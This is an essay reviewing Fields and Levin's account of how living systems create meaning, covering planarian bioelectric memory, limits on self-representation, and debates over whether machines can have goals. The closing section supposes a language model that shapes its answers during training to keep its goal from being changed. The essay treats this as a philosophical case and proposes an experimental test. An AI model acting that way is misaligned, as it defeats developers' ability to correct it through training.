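Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If the head and tail are cut off, the trunk normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In *Long-term, stochastic editing of regenerative anatomy via targeting endogenous bioelectric gradients* (2017), Fallon Durant and colleagues cut trunk fragments from *Dugesia japonica* and put them for about three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. The fragments then finished regenerating in plain water. About a quarter of them grew a second head in place of a tail, and most of the others looked normal.

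The drug gave about a quarter of the worms two heads, but it also altered worms that looked normal. When Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking worms again, this time without the drug, about a quarter of them grew two heads. Unaffected worms should all have regrown one head and one tail.

The researchers then found that these worms differed from untreated worms in the pattern of resting voltage across the body, but matched them in their tissues, the activity of key genes that distinguish head from tail, and the distribution of their stem cells. When Durant and colleagues reversed the altered electrical state with a further treatment, later regeneration returned to normal.

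Levin's group calls the voltage pattern a memory for several reasons. A past event produced it, and it outlasted that event with no change to the DNA sequence. It has no visible effect until the tissue is injured, and experimenters can rewrite it. Unlike a scar, which also outlasts its cause, the pattern guides what the tissue builds after the next wound.

The result also addresses the possibility that blocked channels disrupted regeneration in the simpler experiment in some way unrelated to voltage. The octanol was gone by the second cut, so blocked channels can't have produced the second heads directly. The reversal suggests that the voltage matters, although a drug that changes voltage may change other things too.

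Some treated worms grew one head and others grew two, so the treatment changed the odds of growing two heads rather than leaving a definite stored instruction to do so. This still supports Fields and Levin's argument, because the same wound, in worms with the same genome, can lead to a head in a treated worm and a tail in an untreated one. Of the experiments they cite, this one comes closest to showing that a signal's effect depends on a standard inside the organism, and that experimenters can change that standard.

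### How a system represents itself

A system could have objects, attention and memories without connecting any of them to itself. Some behaviour needs little such connection. In chemotaxis, *E. coli* lengthens its run in the same way whether it has swum into richer water or an experimenter has added aspartate around it. The cell has no known way of telling whether it has moved or the water has changed. Animals often can tell, because the brain compares what it senses with the commands it has just sent to the muscles.

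Monitoring one's own energy is a more basic form of self-reference. Fields and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy does better if its frames signal how fast they are using it and a separate monitor tracks how much is left. They identify these functions with the stress signals found in all organisms, including bacteria. In mammals, the brainstem does much of this monitoring. The signals concern the organism itself and affect what it does next. For example, a low reading can make food more salient. On this account, a self starts as another thing the system measures, but one its survival depends on. The 2020 paper also cites work linking the human sense of self to the brain's perception of the inside of the body.

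In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue that adding a component to observe or control a system can never give the system a full representation of itself. This monitor receives only what crosses its own boundary, so it doesn't observe its own inner workings, and a second monitor that observed the first would have the same limitation. A system's model of itself is therefore a rule of thumb that the system generally can't test. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that observing a system's inputs and outputs can't reveal which program it is running, and Dietrich and Fields infer from this that no system can learn its own program by observation. Fields and Glazebrook argue that a finite system can't even determine whether it consists of separable parts.

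Self-models can be useful despite these limits, just as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge without knowing how the engine works. But an organism can refer a memory to itself only through the few features of itself that it measures, much as the owner recognises the laptop by its scratches. This counts against the idea that an organism first has a complete self and then refers its experiences to it.

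### From molecules to lineages

Fields and Levin conclude the 2020 paper by calling meaning "a multi-scale phenomenon". *Thoughts and thinkers* (Fields and Levin, 2025) goes further, describing the growth of a body as the construction of a memory at every scale and treating objects and processes as interchangeable descriptions. A flatworm, for example, constantly replaces its cells. To one of those cells, the worm is a stable object that outlives it, but over years the worm looks more like a process that cells pass through. Lineages also exchange information, as when a bacterium passes a gene for antibiotic resistance to an unrelated species.

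The 2025 paper also concludes that doctors and engineers may do better to communicate with a living system at the right scale than to manipulate its parts. In the planarian experiment, for example, Durant and colleagues changed a voltage pattern, and the worm's cells built a head without the researchers having to identify the genes involved and edit them one by one.

In a 2025 thesis, Rorot places this scale-free approach among the proposals that grew out of researchers' increasing use of "communication" as a framework. Rorot adds that philosophers have given limited attention to the word's complex roles in biology. A word used this widely may not always refer to the same thing. If the test for what a signal means differed between cells and whole organisms, "the same account at every scale" could be a single name for several relations.

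Fields and Levin could reply that the way people usually use words doesn't settle what the mechanisms have in common. They could also propose the same test at every scale, which is to keep the signal the same, change the internal standard, and see whether the system responds differently. The test works for a cell, whose response to a given concentration of aspartate depends on the methylation of its receptors, and for tissue, where the same cut can produce a tail or a head.

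The result is less clear for lineages. The *E. coli* that evolved without maltose came to respond differently to lactose. But each cell did its own sensing, and some cells left more descendants than others. The lineage itself didn't measure anything or correct an error of its own. Fields and Levin would need to show that something at the scale of the lineage acts as the receiver, or accept that the lineage supplies standards that only its members use.

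At the smallest scales, the account applies too easily. Fields and colleagues state that their quantum formulation has the same form for interacting particles, cells, populations and black holes. This would keep the account the same at every scale, but it would no longer distinguish an organism from a pair of particles. To recover that distinction, they have to appeal to something the formalism doesn't guarantee, such as the limited energy that forces a living system to choose which differences are worth detecting.

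## Can an artificial system have meanings and goals of its own?

*How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?* has no section on machines, but it cites several works on artificial systems. Early on, Fields and Levin cite two classic critics of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on a bodily grasp of situations that nobody can write down as rules. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers make sense to Chinese readers, but the person understands none of them. Fields and Levin also cite a survey of neuromorphic hardware, which imitates networks of neurons in electronic circuits. Near the end they cite a 2020 experiment in which Levin and colleagues built small moving organisms from frog cells, following designs from a computer program.

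Fields and Levin's argument about cells can be extended to machines in two ways. On a permissive reading, a difference means something to any system that measures it against a physical standard inside itself and acts on the result. Using the standard takes energy, but it doesn't matter what the energy is for. On a demanding reading, the system must also use energy to maintain itself, as a cell does when it rebuilds the membrane and proteins that hold its standards. The paper's title limits it to living systems, which fits the demanding reading. But the steps of its argument, from reference frames to energy to detection, apply equally well to many machines.

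### Goals without life

Fields and Levin's later statements mostly favour the permissive reading. In *Conversation between Douglas Brash, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, they discuss with Brash, a biophysicist who studies skin cancer, whether having a goal differs from being drawn towards an attractor. Brash thinks of a goal as a stored set point that a system compares with its input, while an attractor seems to him more like a hole that things fall into. Fields doesn't see the distinction. He suggests that an attractor can represent a goal state because each thing moving towards it makes a local measurement of whether it is going up or down. If so, even a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a goal of sorts.

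Levin prefers a scale of goal-directedness that runs from two magnets pulling together to Romeo and Juliet. If someone puts a barrier between the magnets, they press against it and stay there. Romeo and Juliet look for a way around, even one that first takes them further apart. An experimenter therefore has to put an obstacle in front of a system to find out how goal-directed it is.

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe how newts form kidney tubules from cells of different sizes. Normally, eight to ten cells form the tubule's wall in cross-section. When the cells are abnormally large, fewer of them make the same structure, and when they are enormous, a single cell bends around to leave a channel in the middle. This fits the definition of intelligence that Pezzulo and Levin attribute to William James, achieving a fixed goal by variable means.

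Pezzulo and Levin count even a simple set point as a goal, and they compare systems by the size of the goals they can pursue, which they call the cognitive light cone. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar around it, while a person's can include food prices over the coming century. On this measure, a language model working on a long project could have a much larger cone than a bacterium. But the size of a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is, since the executor of a will may work for years towards someone else's ends.

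According to Pezzulo and Levin, organisms are distinctive because they also set new goals and open up new kinds of problems. They recommend building machines from parts that have some autonomy and continually rebuild their abilities, as cells and tissues do. Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology beyond the brain, funds research in Levin's laboratory.

Fields does distinguish organisms from machines. In the interview *The Physics of Free Will*, Fields counts any system with a Markov blanket as an observer, but adds that a laptop does plenty of computing without keeping itself going as a cell does. Molecules, in Fields's view, also compute but need other parts of the cell to rebuild them. Fields treats computing and self-maintenance as separate ideas. The permissive reading ties meaning to computing, and the demanding reading also requires self-maintenance.

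In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) rejects a sharp line between organisms and machines. He argues that both take on, to different degrees, patterns from a non-physical space that also contains the truths of mathematics. The 2020 argument does not depend on this claim, because it relies only on standards that are physically part of a system. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) more modestly propose that scientists judge claims about a system's goals by experiment and by whether the claims lead to the discovery of new abilities.

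### Must something be at stake?

In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) defend a stricter condition. They draw on enactivism, the view that meaning arises from the activity of living beings that must keep producing and maintaining themselves. On this view, things matter only to a precarious being, one that ceases to exist if it stops maintaining itself. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* similarly describes cognition as turning neutral stimuli into distinctions relevant to a system's continued existence.

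Sugar matters to *E. coli* because a cell that runs out of fuel eventually can't replace its proteins and falls apart. A robot with a flat battery can sit unused for a year and work again once someone charges it. The contrast isn't perfect, since a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, suspend nearly all its chemistry for years and then revive. But a revived tardigrade has to resume rebuilding itself, whereas the robot never rebuilt itself in the first place.

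Precariousness also explains where a system's norms come from. *E. coli*'s attraction to artificial sweetener is a mistake by the standard of the cell's own needs. When a faulty thermostat heats a room to forty degrees, that is a mistake only by the standard of what the owner wanted. In *Goals go all the way down*, Levin claims that any system capable of error has norms, but this doesn't settle whose norms they are.

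A better reply from defenders of the permissive reading is that precariousness explains why a signal matters but not what it means. A person who no longer cared about staying alive would still understand a road sign. An enactivist can answer that the person learned to read signs when things did matter to them. That may be true of people, but it doesn't rule out other ways of coming to understand a sign.

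If precariousness is what machines lack, engineers could try to build it in. Froese and Taguchi cite EcoBot-III, a 2010 robot that got its electricity from microbes digesting its food. The robot needed food to run but didn't use it to rebuild its own body.

In *Discussion* (Fields, Solms and Levin), Mark Solms, a neuroscientist who also trained in psychoanalysis, describes a different attempt, a project to build a software agent that has to survive in a virtual environment. The agent needs energy, oxygen and rest. Oxygen runs out quickly, so the agent has to keep interrupting its search for energy in order to breathe. Collisions damage it, and it can repair the damage only by resting, when it can't look for energy. Once the agent has mastered its surroundings, the researchers move the resources. Solms argues that because the agent monitors its own states and its existence depends on them,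 running low on energy is bad from its own point of view.

But the programmers decided which falling number counts as starvation, and they can restart the program after the agent dies. *Synthetic cell research* raises a similar worry about cells built in the laboratory, which have little opportunity to generate meanings if the experimenter fixes both their structure and their environment in advance. The paper therefore favours chemical systems that can adapt and reorganise themselves. By that standard, Solms's project would depend less on whether the agent is made of protein or software than on how much the researchers let it reorganise itself.

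Fields expects that even if researchers built a successful agent, they would still have to convince other people. He suspects that generational change, rather than argument, will solve this problem. That might explain how opinion will change, but it wouldn't make the new opinion correct.

### Relevance, machines and habits

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues object to the idea that computation could be enough. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but an organism's surroundings don't provide one. The organism first has to pick out what is relevant to its life, and they argue that no algorithm can do this. In effect, they use the frame problem as an argument against machine minds.

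However, organisms face the frame problem too. *E. coli* evolved only a few kinds of receptor, so almost everything around it goes undetected. An engineer can give a machine a similarly short list of things to detect. Jaeger and colleagues have a stronger case about how the list grows. Organisms gain new receptors, and new uses for old ones, through living and reproducing. Evolutionary algorithms imitate part of this process, but the programmer usually decides in advance what counts as success.

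In *Every body's gotta eat*, Kathryn Nave criticises the free energy principle. If the principle covers everything that stays distinct from its surroundings, its language of beliefs and goals may be just a convenient way for scientists to describe things. Defenders who mean that language literally must also apply it to merely stable objects, which Nave calls "mathematically-motivated animism". To distinguish organisms from other things, Nave looks at how they are made. A machine has fixed parts that follow fixed rules, while an organism keeps remaking both.

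In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin treats "machine" as a description that suits some purposes better than others. An orthopaedic surgeon should think of the body as a machine, for example, but a psychotherapist shouldn't. This is good advice, but it doesn't answer Nave, because a body replaces its parts however the surgeon describes it. One could reply instead that today's machines have fixed parts and rules, but a machine doesn't have to. Nave would find it much harder to exclude a robot that made its own spare parts and changed its own control rules.

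Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take a middle position. They agree with the enactivists that organisms care about their own continued existence, but point out that people also care about many things that have little to do with survival. They suggest that an artificial agent without a metabolism could have values of its own if its ways of sensing and acting organised themselves into self-sustaining patterns. They want to use the free energy principle to model such patterns, and enactivism to explain why they amount to meaning.

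Habits are an everyday example of such a pattern. Someone who runs every morning feels restless after missing a day, and each run makes the next one more likely. If the runner misses enough days, the habit disappears. The habit therefore has its own conditions for survival, which supply a standard of better and worse.

Smoking supports Kiverstein and colleagues' proposal, because a smoker's cravings sustain the habit even though it harms the body. But a smoker is also a living person who can find the craving distressing. If a robot's habit lapsed, the robot might be no worse off. The proposal explains how a machine could have norms that nobody gave it, but it is less clear that breaking those norms would matter to the machine.

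### Four systems compared

The four systems in the table below get different results under the permissive and demanding readings. The language model is working as an agent on a task such as fixing a bug, and it edits and tests code until the tests pass. The xenobot is an organism that Levin and colleagues built from cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*.

| System | Internal standard | Who or what set it | Who or what maintains it | What the system loses if it fails |
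|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The set temperature | The owner | The household, through electricity and repairs | Nothing, though the room gets cold |
| *E. coli* | Baseline receptor activity, with a chemical memory of recent conditions | Evolution and the cell's recent surroundings | The cell's own metabolism | Food, and possibly its life |
| Language model as an agent | Trained weights and current instructions | Developers and users | The data centre and its staff | The task, while the weights stay the same |
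| Xenobot | The cells' normal voltages and chemistry | Frog evolution, with a computer program choosing how to arrange the cells | The cells' metabolism, fuelled by stored yolk | Its cells, and eventually its whole body |

On the permissive reading, all four have meanings and goals. The language model probably has the widest range of them, since the same test result can lead it to make very different edits depending on its instructions. On the demanding reading, *E. coli* has meanings and goals, but the thermostat and the language model don't.

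The origin of a standard can't separate organisms from artificial systems. No bacterium chose its own baseline, so if a standard from elsewhere could never be a system's own, organisms wouldn't have meanings either. How a system uses energy matters more than who supplies it. A hospital patient on a feeding tube depends on other people for food, but the patient's body still uses that food to rebuild itself. In a data centre, electricity runs a language model's computations without rebuilding anything, and technicians replace the chips that wear out.

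Looking at what the system loses is a better guide, but the criterion needs careful wording. A bacterium in a rich broth can lose its chemotaxis and still grow well, so losing one standard needn't threaten its life. The demanding reading should therefore require that the system has to maintain itself and that the standard generally helps it do so. Chemotaxis meets both conditions. The language model's standards help it finish tasks, but its survival depends on what its developers decide to do with it.

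The xenobot is a mixed case. Its cells maintain themselves, but it has no mouth, so it dies after its yolk runs out. The computer program selected walking xenobot designs that travelled far. Contracting heart muscle cells moved the body, but the xenobot had no way to measure how far it had gone and no standard for how far it should go. On the demanding reading, its cells have meanings of their own, but the body's apparent goal of travelling far belongs to the designers. The xenobot also shows that a new kind of body can have something at stake, although its cells evolved in frogs.

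### A language model that considers its own training

Suppose a language model, partway through training, starts to reason about how its actions will shape later versions of itself. It concludes that its developers want it to have a certain goal, and chooses its answers so that training will preserve that goal.

Such a plan could work if training strengthens some of the model's behaviour. In the conversation with Brash, Levin describes a simpler case, a thermostat with an extra part that checks whether anything is tampering with its set point. Levin argues that organisms need such defences against exploitation by other organisms. One kind of wasp, for example, can make a leaf grow a gall around the wasp's embryo.

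The imagined model's reasoning resembles the extra part in Levin's thermostat, because the model treats a goal as something that could change and considers how to keep it. That would be better evidence of a goal than finishing a task, which a system can do without representing the goal. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. To test this, researchers could apply Levin's idea of getting in a system's way. They could vary which action would preserve the goal and see whether the model changes its behaviour to match.

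On Kiverstein and colleagues' view, it would also matter whether the reasoning worked. If a tendency to protect a goal led the model to act in ways that made training strengthen that tendency, the pattern would sustain itself much as a habit does, and it could last for reasons the developers never intended. The goal could still be the model's own even though it came from the developers, just as a bacterium's inherited baseline can be its own.

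Even then, the model might not need anything. Passing a goal on to a later version doesn't feed or repair the model doing the reasoning, and that model might be no worse off if the goal changed. An enactivist could therefore accept that the model has a goal and still deny that anything matters to it.
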